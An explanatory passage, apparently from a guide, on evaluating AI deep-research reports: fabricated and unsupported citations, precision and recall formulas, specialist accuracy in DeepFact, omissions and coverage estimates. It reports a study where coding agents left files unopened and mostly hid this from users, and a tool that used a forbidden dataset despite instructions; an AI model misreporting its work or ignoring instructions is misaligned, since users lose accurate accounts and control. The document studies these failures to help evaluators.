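In recent tests, how often a model invented references depended mainly on whether it searched the web. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (September 2026) tested models without web search and found fabrication rates from 10.2% to 98.4%. Five models released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of references and got every bibliographic detail right in 31.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, partly because it declined to answer about half the time.

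In October, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) reported better results, also without search, in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*. They asked GPT-5.5 for 20 relevant references for each of 1,000 papers. Using bibliographic databases, they confirmed 78.3% of the references at low reasoning effort and 84.8% at high effort. Another 9% and 8%, respectively, were possible matches, leaving 12.4% and 6.8% unresolved. They note that the unresolved share is not a fabrication rate, because a publication can exist even if the search fails to find it.

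Models that search invent far fewer citations. In November, *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of questions about Thai law, found that 13 proprietary models with a search tool invented almost no legal citations. Some small models that rarely or never used the tool invented around a fifth of the sections they cited. *BizSage* (2026) checked citations in 20 literature surveys from each of several research agents. The system it introduces invented none of its 894 citations, and two others invented five and two. But about 40% of the real works cited by InternAgent-1.5, one of those two, were from unrelated fields.

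A judge checking a current deep research report should therefore expect to find few invented sources and many more real ones that do not support the claims they are cited for. The published literature that agents read also contains fabricated citations. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a *Lancet* study that found 4,046 of them in 2,810 biomedical papers.

### Finding the passage and judging support

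The quickest way to find a passage is to search the source for a number or an unusual term from the claim. A text search can't read scanned images, and Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, note that the journal *Weather* provides most of its articles from before about 2005 only in that form. Some systems make the search unnecessary by supplying a quotation. In *Verifiable by Construction*, 97.9% of Claude Opus 5's claims had a citation whose quotation matched the source word for word. The judge still has to decide whether the quotation supports the claim.

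Reading the text around a cited passage helps, because a source may mention a topic without having studied it. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three AI tools all 102 articles in a published review of the Spanish plume, a weather pattern linked to severe storms. All three tools recognised the 18 articles that dealt with it substantially, but they also classified as substantial between 40% and 79% of the 84 that only mentioned it in passing. The researchers recommend treating an AI-written synthesis as a list of claims to verify.

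A source can support all of a claim, part of it or none. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) also has a category for claims that are broader than the source's finding. Partial support is easy to miss because the details a reader checks first may be correct. One report in the *DeepFact* study cited a correlation of 0.798 as evidence that positive emotions go with greater engagement in language learning, and added that anxiety reduces participation. The correlation was in the source, but it was for a single measure of emotions that did not separate positive from negative ones.

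Models also exaggerate how closely a source matches a question. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) examined cases in which AI systems said that a paper they had been given nearly matched a research question. Independent checks rejected 26 of 38 such claims. When the systems checked their own claims, they rejected 21 of those 26, along with 3 of the 12 correct ones.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) compared, on a larger scale, how often cited pages are relevant with how often they support the claims attributed to them. They tested 14 models as research agents, 11 of them frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For each of the 11, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the facts attributed to them. When the limit on tool calls rose from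 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

An LLM judge gave these verdicts, after the researchers had reviewed 50 to 100 of them by hand. The judge counted uncertain cases as failures, and the software applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, including some it may not have been meant to cover. Both choices lower the scores, so the true support rates may be higher. They are less likely to explain the large gap between relevance and support or the steep fall in GPT-5.4's score.

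Sometimes neither a person nor a model can tell what a claim means. In their follow-up on citations, Hwang and colleagues found that claims from Elicit often confused researchers. Without those claims, the researchers agreed with the LLM judge 75% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported and 81% of the time on whether a single citation supported it. A judge who can't work out what a claim means should record that as a fault in the report instead of guessing.

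### Looking for better evidence

*CompareDR* (2026) instructs an AI checker to judge separately whether the cited sources support a claim and whether the claim is true. The same instructions would also suit human checkers. The checker may use only the sources that the report cited for the claim when judging support, but any available evidence when judging truth. A good source found later can't improve the verdict on the citation, and failure to open a source doesn't count as evidence against the claim.

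Searching for contrary evidence matters most when the source is old or second-hand. While re-examining an older set of fact-checks, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues found a claim that ADHD medication does not raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The study behind the claim supported it, but newer studies with longer follow-up have reported a modest increase in cardiovascular disease.

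In another case, a report stated that researchers had proposed training dedicated models to evaluate long texts, and cited a paper that describes earlier work that way. The AI checker accepted the claim. The human expert checked the earlier work and found that the researchers had used existing language models as judges instead of training one. The report had repeated an error in the paper it cited.

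### Citation precision and recall

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, turned verdicts on citations into the two scores that later studies have adapted, citation recall and citation precision. They define recall as:

recall = claims fully supported by their citations / all claims that need support

Every statement about the outside world needs support under this definition, even an obvious one. The formula for precision distinguishes full from partial support:

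precision = (F + P) / N

N is the number of citations in the report, and F is the number that fully support their claim. P is the number that support only part of their claim, counted only when the claim's citations together support all of it and no single one does.

Take a report with ten claims and twelve citations:

| Claim | Citations | What the judge finds | Claims fully supported | Citations that count |
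|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 4 | Each source supports its claim | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | Each source supports a different half | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | One source supports everything, the other only part | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | Both sources support the same half | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | Neither source supports the claim | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | The claim is true | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | The claim is false | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **12** | | **6** | **7** |

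Recall is 6/10, or 60%. Precision is (5 + 2)/12, or 58%.

Other definitions of precision can give different results. In the human evaluation for *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023), a partial citation counts whenever the claim as a whole has full support. The second citation for claim 6 would then count, and precision would be 8/12, or 67%. *Wyvern* (2026) uses a language model to decide which citations count. If the citations together support a claim, each one counts if it is sufficient alone or if the claim would lose its support without it, which again gives 58% here. A difference of about eight points between two systems could therefore come entirely from using different formulas.

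The scores have two larger weaknesses. First, precision ignores uncited claims. If the report's author deleted all four citations for claims 7 and 8, precision would rise to 7/8, or 88%, although the text would be no more accurate and would be harder to check. Recall would stay at 60%, which is a good reason to report both scores. Second, recall treats claims 9 and 10 alike, though one is true and the other false. To tell them apart, the judge has to search for evidence outside the report.

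The second weakness is that neither score depends on the quality of the source. A high score shows only that the report represents its sources faithfully. If claims 1 and 2 accurately repeat a study that later research has overturned, they still count in full towards both scores, and the report's author could raise those scores by adding more claims from the same study.

When Liu and colleagues applied the scores to four AI search engines in early 2023, average recall was 51.5% and average precision was 74.5%. Those products are now obsolete, and *Verifiable by Construction* reports that current models cite something for nearly every claim. However, Onweller and colleagues still found many citations that did not support the claims they were attached to. Unsuitable citations now seem to be a bigger problem than missing ones.

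### How well specialists find errors

All these scores rely on the assumption that the judge's verdicts are correct. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues tested that assumption in *DeepFact* (March 2026). They recruited doctoral students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each student had published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author in the area they would judge. Each wrote six research questions in that area, which were answered by three deep research systems, one from OpenAI, one from Google and one open-source. Each student then chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking, one from each system. The main test used 15 reports, which implies five students.

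The researchers sampled 40 claims per report, favouring the important and doubtful ones. Hidden test claims with known answers made up about a quarter of the material. Of these 143 test claims, 120 were planted errors and 23 were true. The specialists knew that there were hidden tests and that they had to pass them to receive full payment.

The researchers based the planted errors on mistakes that deep research systems had made in a pilot study. They sorted those mistakes into 22 types across three stages of research:

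- **Collecting evidence.** The six types include invented sources, outdated sources and real findings credited to the wrong paper. In one planted error, the researchers swapped two papers on antibiotic resistance in soil, so that each got credit for the other's finding.
- **Analysing it.** The nine types include distorted numbers, claims of causation based on correlation, and results from different studies merged into one. One planted error changed the frequency of resistance genes from about one in 1,000 bacterial cells to one in 300.
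- **Generalising from it.** The seven types include dropped conditions and general conclusions from a single small study. In one original sentence, perseverance was among the factors associated with language learners' listening scores. The altered version made it the primary factor and gave motivation and age little influence.

Errors like these are hard to notice when reading, because the altered sentence is still plausible and fits its context. The specialists could look for evidence but had many claims to check. In the pilot study, annotators' attention declined over long sessions, and even a small mismatch between their speciality and the topic made them slower and less accurate.

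Working alone, the specialists gave the right verdict on 60.8% of the hidden claims, although they had reported high confidence. Errors in the answer key probably don't explain this result. About a month after the checking ended, the researchers showed the specialists how they had made the test claims, and the specialists confirmed 99.3% of the answers.

### What 60.8% implies

An accuracy of 60.8% means the specialists gave 87 correct verdicts out of 143. The study does not report how many of these were planted errors caught and how many were true claims accepted. If the specialists accepted all 23 true claims, they caught 64 of the 120 errors (53%) and passed the other 56 as supported. If they wrongly rejected every true claim, which is very unlikely, they caught 87 errors (73%) and passed 33. If they accepted at least 12 of the true claims, they caught at most 75 errors (63%).

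This calculation assumes that only two verdicts were possible, supported and unsupported. The study scored AI checkers this way, merging contradicted and inconclusive claims into one category, but does not explicitly say that it scored the specialists the same way. It seems to have done so, because the hidden claims have only those two labels and the specialists chose an error type for each claim they marked unsupported. If the scoring did distinguish contradicted from inconclusive claims, specialists would have lost the point for rejecting a false claim under the wrong label, and would have caught more errors than these figures suggest.

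Accuracy depends heavily on how many of the test claims are true. A person who marked every claim unsupported without reading any would have scored 84% (120 of 143). If half of the claims had been true, specialists who caught errors and accepted true claims at the same rates would have scored anywhere between 36% and 77%. Their 60.8% accuracy is therefore a poor estimate of how often specialists would be right about an ordinary report. The share of errors they caught is more useful, although it comes from only five people and 15 reports.

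Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Excluding the planted errors, 27.0% of the test claims were unsupported according to the final labels. The sample favoured doubtful claims, so this is not the error rate for whole reports, and the systems that wrote the reports date from 2025. Suppose a judge checks 100 claims like these, catches 55% of the errors and accepts 90% of the supported claims. The judge would accept 66 supported claims and 12 unsupported ones, so about one in seven accepted claims would be unsupported.

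Adding a second specialist may not solve this. In the pilot study, second annotators from a slightly different field often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the verdicts more accurate.

### Reviewing AI verdicts

The same specialists then took part in three audit rounds, in each of which an AI agent checked the claims and gave a verdict with its reasons. Where its verdict differed from the current one, the specialist compared the reasons for both and kept or changed the current verdict. The specialists knew that both they and the agents could be wrong, but not how good the agents were. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4% after the first round, which used a general agent running on GPT-4.1. It rose to about 86% after the second, which used the researchers' own checker, DeepFact-Eval, on the same model, and to 90.9% after the third, which used DeepFact-Eval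 on GPT-5.

The study gives a breakdown of how verdicts changed. The shares that ended up correct add up to the accuracy after the first audit, so it describes that round only:

| Specialist alone | AI agent | Specialist after the audit | Share of hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |
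| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |

The specialist was initially wrong and the agent right on 28.0% of claims, and the specialist adopted the correct verdict in 80% of those cases (22.4% of all claims). On another 16.1% of claims, the specialist was initially right and the agent wrong, and the specialist kept the correct verdict in 83% of those cases (13.3% of all claims). The specialists were not just deferring to the agent, since always following it would have made them right on 72.8% of claims, and they reached 80.4%.

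For the remaining 16 claims (11.2%), both were wrong and the specialist's verdict did not change. With only two possible verdicts, they must have given the same wrong one, so there was no disagreement to prompt another look. After the third audit only 13 claims still had the wrong verdict, so the later agents must have helped to correct at least three of these 16. A judge who reopens only disputed claims will miss such errors, and should also recheck a few claims that everyone agrees on.

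The final accuracy corresponds to 130 correct verdicts. At most 23 of these were on true claims, so by then the specialists had caught at least 107 of the 120 planted errors (89%), up from between 53% and 73% at the start. The study doesn't establish how much of this large improvement came from the AI's evidence.

The specialists saw the same claims again in later rounds, and a second look can help even without AI, but no comparison group rechecked its verdicts unaided. Specialists could also use the disagreements to choose which claims to reconsider, and this might help even if the agent's reasons were worthless. A fair test would have one group recheck everything unaided, a second see only which claims were in dispute, and a third also see the agent's full reasons.

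Another difficulty is that 84% of the test claims were false, so anything that made the specialists more suspicious would have raised their scores. By the end, they could have been wrongly rejecting as many as 13 of the 23 true claims. The first round is some evidence that they weren't merely suspicious, since they accepted most of the agent's correct verdicts and rejected most of its wrong ones. Separate scores for true and false claims would show whether suspicion explains the improvement.

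The researchers also tested how much auditing is necessary by replaying the rounds with only some of the disputes. With half the disputes, accuracy after the third round was 85.3% instead of 90.9%. In another test, they changed a verdict only when the specialist and an AI auditor agreed. This made the second round slightly better and the third slightly worse.

DeepFact-Eval agreed with the final labels on 83.4% of all test claims when running on GPT-4.1 and 87.2% on GPT-5, while the best older fact-checking program reached 58.5%. This comparison somewhat favours DeepFact-Eval, because the specialists had settled many of the labels while looking at its arguments. The researchers acknowledge that the labels may drift towards the agents' reasoning style, and plan to have experts recheck them periodically.

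### Expert checks of Kosmos

Other studies have had experts check claims without testing the experts themselves. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that analyses a dataset and searches the literature for up to 12 hours before writing its reports. Every statement in the reports cites either a publication or the code that produced it. The developers extracted 102 statements from three reports and had scientists judge each as supported or refuted. The scientists could not see the cited papers or code, and had to reproduce the result with their own analysis or find support in the literature.

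They judged 79.4% of the statements accurate. Results differed by type:

| Type of statement | Judged accurate | Implied number of statements |
|---|---|---|
| Based on data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Based on the literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |

Only 19 of the statements were interpretive, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The low figure still makes sense, because no single passage or calculation supports such a statement, and a mistake in either the data or the literature can undermine it. A judge with limited time should include plenty of these statements in the sample, especially because a report's recommendations often depend on them.

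These percentages measure whether the statements were true, not citation precision. The scientists never saw the citations, so a true statement with an unsuitable citation would still count as correct. There were no planted errors, so nobody knows how many false statements the scientists accepted. If they missed errors as often as the *DeepFact* specialists did, the real accuracy was lower than 79.4%.

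*When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025), an outside audit, examined three of Kosmos's hypotheses more closely by repeating the analyses and testing whether randomly chosen genes would do as well. The first hypothesis was that the activity of certain DNA repair genes predicts how strongly cells respond to radiation. The correlation, based on only four cell lines, was weakly negative, and 75.6% of random gene sets produced one at least as strong. The second named two genes as predictors of other responses to radiation. One, CDO1, held up well, since only 0.39% of random genes matched it, but the other did no better than chance. The third, about survival in prostate cancer, remained uncertain. A judge who opened the code behind the first claim might have confirmed that the calculation was correct without discovering that the result didn't support the hypothesis.

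### Disagreement over news claims

In *NewsBench*, Wilde and colleagues had specialists with fact-checking experience judge whether claims in AI answers about the news were true. The specialists were to mark a claim false only when clear evidence contradicted it. Their agreement was low on a test set of about 300 claims, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39. Agreement was higher when experts classified the type of source an answer cited, with an alpha of 0.83.

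Most of the disagreement was about how strictly to read a claim. One answer stated that most countries openly say that the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two specialists could find the same government statements and still disagree about whether they amounted to "most". Written rules for words such as "most", "all" and "leading" would probably prevent some of these disputes. The *DeepFact* results are a reason not to expect too much from such rules, since judges who read a claim the same way can still miss the same error.

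Wilde and colleagues then used an AI judge to check the answers of four models with web search. It marked 0.85% of GPT-5.5's claims as false, 3.07% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, 3.62% of Grok 4.3's and 4.30% of Claude Opus 4.7's. Because each answer contains more than ten claims, the share of answers with at least one false claim was higher, ranging from 8.9% for GPT-5.5 to 42.9% for Grok. Claude had the best average source quality, yet 41.1% of its answers contained a claim that the judge considered false. These figures are uncertain because the AI judge tends to reject claims that experts accept, and because it runs partly on GPT-5.5, the model with the best result.

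The experts were not always right when they disagreed with the AI judge. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that the AI had marked false and the experts had passed as true. For 60% of these claims, they concluded that the AI was right or that the claim was ambiguous and had an identifiable problem. For example, one answer stated that all restrictions on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. The 60% combines clear errors with debatable cases, so it does not show how many false claims the experts missed. The review also covered only claims that the AI had flagged, so it could not find false claims that both the AI and the experts had passed.

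## Judging what a report leaves out

Omissions are harder to check than claims because the report contains no sentence to start from. The people who most need the report are also the least likely to notice what is missing, because they don't yet know the field.

Ong, Merle and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Dilemma of AI Use in Medical Research and Knowledge Synthesis*, tested deep research tools on their own specialism, oculomics, which studies what the eye can reveal about general health. In early 2025 they had four tools write a review of the field, and noticed that the tools were inconsistent about including its landmark papers. They showed the review they found most convincing, OpenAI's, to experts and non-experts. The non-experts struggled to tell it from a conventional review. The experts found it broadly sound and readable, but noted invented references, factual errors and a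 lack of depth.

The two groups had different tasks, which probably explains some of the gap. The experts assessed accuracy, structure and depth of synthesis, while the non-experts gave only an overall impression. Newer systems have replaced all four tools, but readers can still learn from one of the errors, a claim that no AI devices for oculomics had regulatory approval when some did. When an agent fails to find something, it may write that the thing does not exist. Sentences such as "no trials have tested this" are therefore worth checking with a separate search, because they are among the few places where a reader can see that the report may have missed something.

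A judge can't rely much on an agent's own account of how thoroughly it has read. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn’t do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 frontier agents collections of code or documents to review. In two thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened, and in about four fifths of those it did not tell the user. In the runs with these misleading reports, agents missed planted defects almost twice as often as in runs where they opened every file. The agents were reviewing supplied files, not searching the web, but a judge has equal reason to compare a research report's description of its search with the activity history.

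### Writing down what the report should contain

A judge can list the points a good answer must include before opening the report, then mark each one as present, partly present or absent. The list has to come first because a reader of a fluent report can easily come to believe that the topics it covers are the ones that matter.

Judgments about what a report leaves out can depend on which expert listed what it should contain. In *OpenScholar*, Asai, He and colleagues (2024) had pairs of specialists search the web and list what a correct answer needed for each of 100 computer science questions, an average of 4.4 points per question. For ten questions, the two specialists wrote separate lists, and the researchers scored answers from four AI services against each list. The two sets of scores had an average correlation of about 0.6, so which answer looked most complete depended partly on whose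 list they used. This correlation is a rough estimate because there were only four answers per question.

The specialists also tended to ask for background that language models are good at supplying but that the question did not strictly require. They could also revise their lists after seeing the AI services' answers. This may have reminded them of forgotten points, but it may also have made the lists more like what AI systems usually mention.

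Detailed lists of criteria take a lot of time to write. Experts spent more than 2,800 hours on the *ResearchRubrics* benchmark, which has just over 2,500 criteria, or roughly an hour per criterion. The leading agents of 2025 met fewer than 68% of the criteria on average. One of the two main reasons was that they missed implicit context, meaning things the user needed but had not stated. A list based only on the wording of the question would omit the same things.

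Checking two reports against even a short list of points can reveal omissions they share. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) includes a pair of reports on whether small language models learn more from distillation (training on a larger model's output) or from reinforcement learning. The better report covered three points about distillation that the other lacked, but both missed three other points, including industry case studies. A judge who only chose between them would have recorded which report was better, but not what both lacked.

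### Comparing with a published review

If someone has already reviewed the literature, the judge can use that review as a checklist. Al Kalbani and colleagues did this with their 102 articles on the Spanish plume. Five AI tools searched for articles containing that phrase. The best, OpenAI's Codex, found 42 of the 102, and the five together found 57. A reader with only Codex's list would have had no reason to suspect that it was missing 60 articles.

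Access to journals explained much of the shortfall. When the researchers logged in to their university library, Codex found 82 articles and Claude Code found 79, up from 15. Without controlled library access, the five tools found 78% of the articles published from 2020 onwards, but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. They found 37% of the articles in *Weather*, the journal that published the most of this literature. Ong and colleagues also warn of a bias towards open-access work. A judge who doesn't know the subject well can still check a reference list for similar gaps by decade and publisher.

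This check works only for topics that someone has already reviewed, and the review won't cover work published after its search ended. The agent may also find the review and copy from it. Al Kalbani and colleagues had to exclude a search by Google's NotebookLM because it used the published dataset of articles despite an instruction not to.

A single expert report is also an incomplete standard. *RubricAtlas* (2026) pools the analyses from expert reports of the same type, and the median report contains only 54% of them. An agent graded against one report could therefore lose marks for omitting a topic that only that expert favors, and get no credit for an important point that the expert left out. To address this, *RubricAtlas* separates out the analyses that appear in a majority of the expert reports.

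Lists of relevant papers have the same problem. *Large Knowledge Model* (2026) started from a benchmark of 279 scientific claims, for which people had identified 460 relevant pairs of claim and paper. A wider search raised the number of known pairs to 1,125. Two AI models had to agree before a new pair counted, so some may be mistakes. But if most are correct, a system that had found every pair on the original list would have found well under half of the relevant pairs.

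### Testing for key papers

A quicker test is to list five or ten papers that any specialist would expect and check whether they are in the references. This takes a few minutes and catches serious failures that can be missed in an overall score.

In *LLMs for Academic Workflows* (Chaudhry, Hao and Alwahaby, 2026), two specialists in AI and education rated 20 AI-written reviews on 15 dimensions, for a maximum of 75 points. Every review scored between 52 and 61, which counted as "good" or "excellent". One of them, on ethics and algorithmic bias in education, scored 57 without citing anything by Wayne Holmes or Ryan Baker, whose work Chaudhry and colleagues consider critical to the subject. The model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, is obsolete, and it worked from papers in two open databases that may not have contained the missing work. But the scoring problem does not depend on the model, because each dimension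 is scored from 1 to 5, and even the lowest mark on one dimension lowers a review's total by only four points.

The presence of well-known papers in a report is weaker evidence about its coverage than their absence, because famous papers are the easiest to find. In the Spanish plume study, the tools together found three of the four articles specifically about the phenomenon. A judge who looked for only those four would have been fairly satisfied, although the tools missed 45 of the 102 articles.

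The user can also spoil the test by naming the key papers in the prompt. Ong and colleagues did this to make coverage of landmark papers more consistent, and it reduced the number of invented references. But if the report then includes those papers, that shows only that the agent followed instructions. A judge who wants to both help the agent and test it can leave some of the key papers out of the prompt.

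### Searching again

An independent search can find papers that nobody thought to list. It takes longer than the other checks, and someone has to decide which results are relevant. A missing paper is not necessarily a fault, since a good review leaves out weak and repetitive studies. The judge should ask whether the missing paper would change or qualify a conclusion.

Using another AI tool for the search saves time but is a weaker check, and the judge learns little if it finds nothing new. *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows* (Kudelka, 2026) compared four tools with a librarian's search in three databases. In 16 runs, prompts in ordinary language often returned fewer records than requested, and the results overlapped little with the librarian's. Structured queries, which combine terms with AND and OR, produced more records that could be traced, but the results still changed from run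 to run. The AI Search Evidence Wiki, a collection of research on AI-assisted academic search, summarises comparisons of Elicit with searches completed for evidence syntheses. A higher share of Elicit's results were relevant, but it missed more of the relevant literature, and its results also varied.

### Estimating the size of a literature from two searches

A judge can use two independent searches to estimate how many papers both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

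Suppose search A finds 40 relevant papers, search B finds 30, and 20 papers appear in both. Search B has found 20 of A's 40 papers, or half. If B is equally good at finding the papers that A missed, it has found about half of the whole literature. Its 30 papers then imply a total of about 60:

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

Together, the searches found 50 different papers out of an estimated 60, so about ten are still missing. A report that cites 24 relevant papers covers about 24/60, or 40%, of the literature. With numbers this small, chance alone could plausibly put the total anywhere from 50 to 71, and the report's coverage anywhere from 34% to 48%.

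The larger risk is that the assumption is false. Search engines tend to rank well-known papers highly, so two searches often find the same ones. Suppose the field really consists of 20 famous papers and 120 obscure ones:

| | In the field | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous papers | 20 | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| Obscure papers | 120 | 20 | 12 | 2 |
| **Total** | **140** | **40** | **30** | **20** |

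The judge sees only that the two searches found 40 and 30 papers, with 20 in common, and again estimates a total of 60. The real total is 140, so a report with 24 relevant papers covers 17% of the literature, not the 40% that the judge's estimate implies. The overlap is large because both searches found the famous papers, and the judge mistakes this for a sign that little is left to find.

If the judge can tell the two groups apart, for example by citation counts, estimating each group separately corrects the error. This gives (20 × 18) / 18 = 20 famous papers and (20 × 12) / 2 = 120 obscure ones. But the second estimate depends on an overlap of two papers. With one shared paper it would be 240, and with three it would be 80.

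The same failure occurred in the Spanish plume study. Codex found 42 of the 102 articles and ChatGPT's deep research agent found 40. All five tools together found only 57, so these two must have had at least 25 in common. The estimate would be at most (42 × 40) / 25, or about 67, which is a third below the actual 102. The two tools ran on the same model and probably ran into many of the same barriers, such as paywalls and old articles available only as scanned images. With library access, Codex found 82 of the 102 articles and Claude Code found 79, so they must have had at least 59 in common, which puts the estimate between 82 and 110.

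The estimate can also be too high. If search A covers medical journals and search B covers engineering, few papers will appear in both. But when the searches use similar tools, the more likely problem is that both miss the same papers. The estimate is then best treated as a minimum for the size of the literature, and the report's coverage is probably lower than calculated.

### OpenScholar and expert ratings of coverage

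Counting papers takes no account of how much a report says about them, so many studies ask experts to rate coverage directly. An early example is the human evaluation of OpenScholar, a system that answers scientific questions by searching 45 million open-access papers. Asai and colleagues had researchers write 108 questions in computer science, physics and biomedicine, together with answers that took them 56 minutes each on average. Sixteen experts then compared these answers with ones from three AI systems, and nobody judged answers to their own questions. The preprint of November 2024 gives these results:

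| System | AI answer preferred | Tie | Expert's answer preferred | Coverage rating compared with the expert's (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% | 0.9 higher |
| OpenScholar with a small model | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% | 0.7 higher |
| GPT-4o without search | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% | 0.2 lower |

The judges seem to have decided many of the comparisons on coverage. The small model's answers were rated worse than the experts' for organisation and relevance, yet the judges preferred them more often than not. In 59 written explanations, the judges gave coverage as a key factor in 29%, relevance in 23%, organisation in 12% and citations in 9%.

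According to the preprint, OpenScholar's answers were also much longer than the experts', 2.4 times as long with GPT-4o and 2.0 times as long with the small model. To test whether length explained the preferences, the researchers had GPT-4o shorten its OpenScholar answers for 50 of the questions to an average of 333 words. The judges preferred the short versions to the experts' answers or declared a tie in 75% of cases, compared with 76.8% for the full answers on all 108 questions. Length alone therefore does not explain the result, though it can raise ratings in other settings.

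The short answers got an average coverage rating of 4.6, compared with 4.38 for the full ones, even though a summary can't contain more than the text it summarises. The ratings come from different sets of questions, which may explain the difference, but they suggest that the expert judges were rating how complete an answer felt for its length. The judges spent about five minutes on each comparison and had no list of what the answer should contain. The study is good evidence that they found more in OpenScholar's answers than in those written by experts, but much weaker evidence about what both left out. Some judges remarked that the papers OpenScholar cited were outdated or less representative than others.

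*Nature* has since accepted the study, as Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) announced in February. Nature Asia (2026) reports similar preference rates for the journal version, about 50% to 70%, and notes the researchers' view that such systems cannot fully automate literature synthesis. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* gives average lengths that differ from those in the preprint. The two versions of OpenScholar averaged 1,447 and 706 words and the experts 424, so the AI answers were about 3.4 and 1.7 times as long.

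The Spanish plume study is a more demanding test of newer systems, because one of the judges had already reviewed the entire literature. Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM each received all 102 articles and wrote a synthesis on ten themes. Two specialists rated the syntheses without knowing which tool had written them. Claude cited 79 of the articles, NotebookLM 41 and Codex 27. The specialist who was lead author on the published review rated Claude's depth and breadth at 4.3 out of 5 and Codex's at 3.0. The other, a severe storms expert who had not worked on that review, gave both tools 2.9.

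The two experts disagreed about whether citing nearly three times as many articles meant better coverage. Claude cited all 18 of the articles that discussed the plume in any depth, but it also cited 61 that only mentioned it. Codex cited 13 of the 18 and only 14 of the others. The lead author also spotted an omission that counting citations would not reveal. None of the three syntheses mentioned that Spain lies on the path of the air from Africa, which is central to the debate about where the plume originates.

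### How the choice of papers changes a review

*Writing literature reviews with AI* (Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues, 2026) shows that an omission can change a review's whole outlook. Researchers and language models rated the relevance of 280 papers on changes in food systems. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the human raters was 0.310, and agreement between humans and models ranged from −0.008 to 0.172. The humans' and the model's selections of papers overlapped by only 20%.

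The same model then used the same prompt to write one review from its own selection and another from the researchers'. The first review was mainstream, technocratic and politically neutral, while the second was critical and paid attention to who holds power in food systems. The researchers hadn't asked for either approach. Their selection included more work from outside the dominant Western research community, and the second review reflected this.

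All the model's reviews seemed well written and well informed at first, including the push-button version, in which it had chosen the papers itself. Closer reading revealed gaps, vague and ambiguous statements, little critical perspective and a limited ability to reorganise the material into a new argument. Lahlou and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the "bias of ignorance", meaning that people don't know what they haven't found. They believe that better prompts can fix most of the other problems, but only if the user knows the field well enough to notice them. To gain that knowledge, users have to read the literature they hoped to avoid reading.

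They attribute the small overlap to the models' preference for mainstream work. This is plausible, and Ong and colleagues noticed a similar tendency in oculomics, but the low agreement between the human raters is another possible reason. If two specialists often disagree about which papers matter, their selections would probably differ considerably too. Lahlou and colleagues also judged the reviews themselves, knew how each had been produced, and covered only one topic. The contrast between the two reviews is still hard to dismiss, and it suggests that a judge could have the agent write a second report from deliberately different sources, such as work from other countries or disciplines, and see whether the conclusions change.

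### Evidence found but not used

An agent can also find important evidence and fail to put it in the report. Huang and colleagues found that reports left out nearly half of the knowledge in the material their agents had retrieved. *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports* (Wu, August 2026) introduced CLAIMPROBE, a way of auditing such losses. It breaks a report into claims and compares them with the evidence the agent retrieved. It measures invented and misattributed claims, as well as necessary-fact recall, which is the share of the facts needed for the answer that the report includes.

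Wu found that strong systems could omit key evidence while their rubric scores remained stable. In a second experiment, Wu replaced only the report-writing component of three deep research systems with one that first extracts facts from the sources and then drafts each section from them. Necessary-fact recall rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, while overall report quality stayed largely the same. A report that had contained half of the necessary facts would now contain 60% to 85% of them. A quality score that barely changes after an improvement of that size is unlikely to help a judge notice when facts are missing.

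CLAIMPROBE compares the report only with what the agent retrieved, so it cannot detect a study the agent never found. An independent search can find missing studies but cannot show why the report omits them. If the activity history lists a missing study, the agent probably left it out while reading or writing, and the user can ask for a revision based on the same sources. If the history doesn't list it, the agent needs to search again, perhaps with access to other databases.

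## How citations, length and polish raise a rating

Judges can see how long a report is, how many citations it has and how well it reads without opening the sources or searching for missing work. These features may lead them to rate the report higher than its contents deserve. The clearest experiments on this used members of the public and answers of a few sentences. Studies of researchers conflict, partly because most measured correlations.

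### Defining and measuring overrating

Overrating means giving a report a better verdict than the same judge would give after checking it:

overrating = rating before checking − rating after checking

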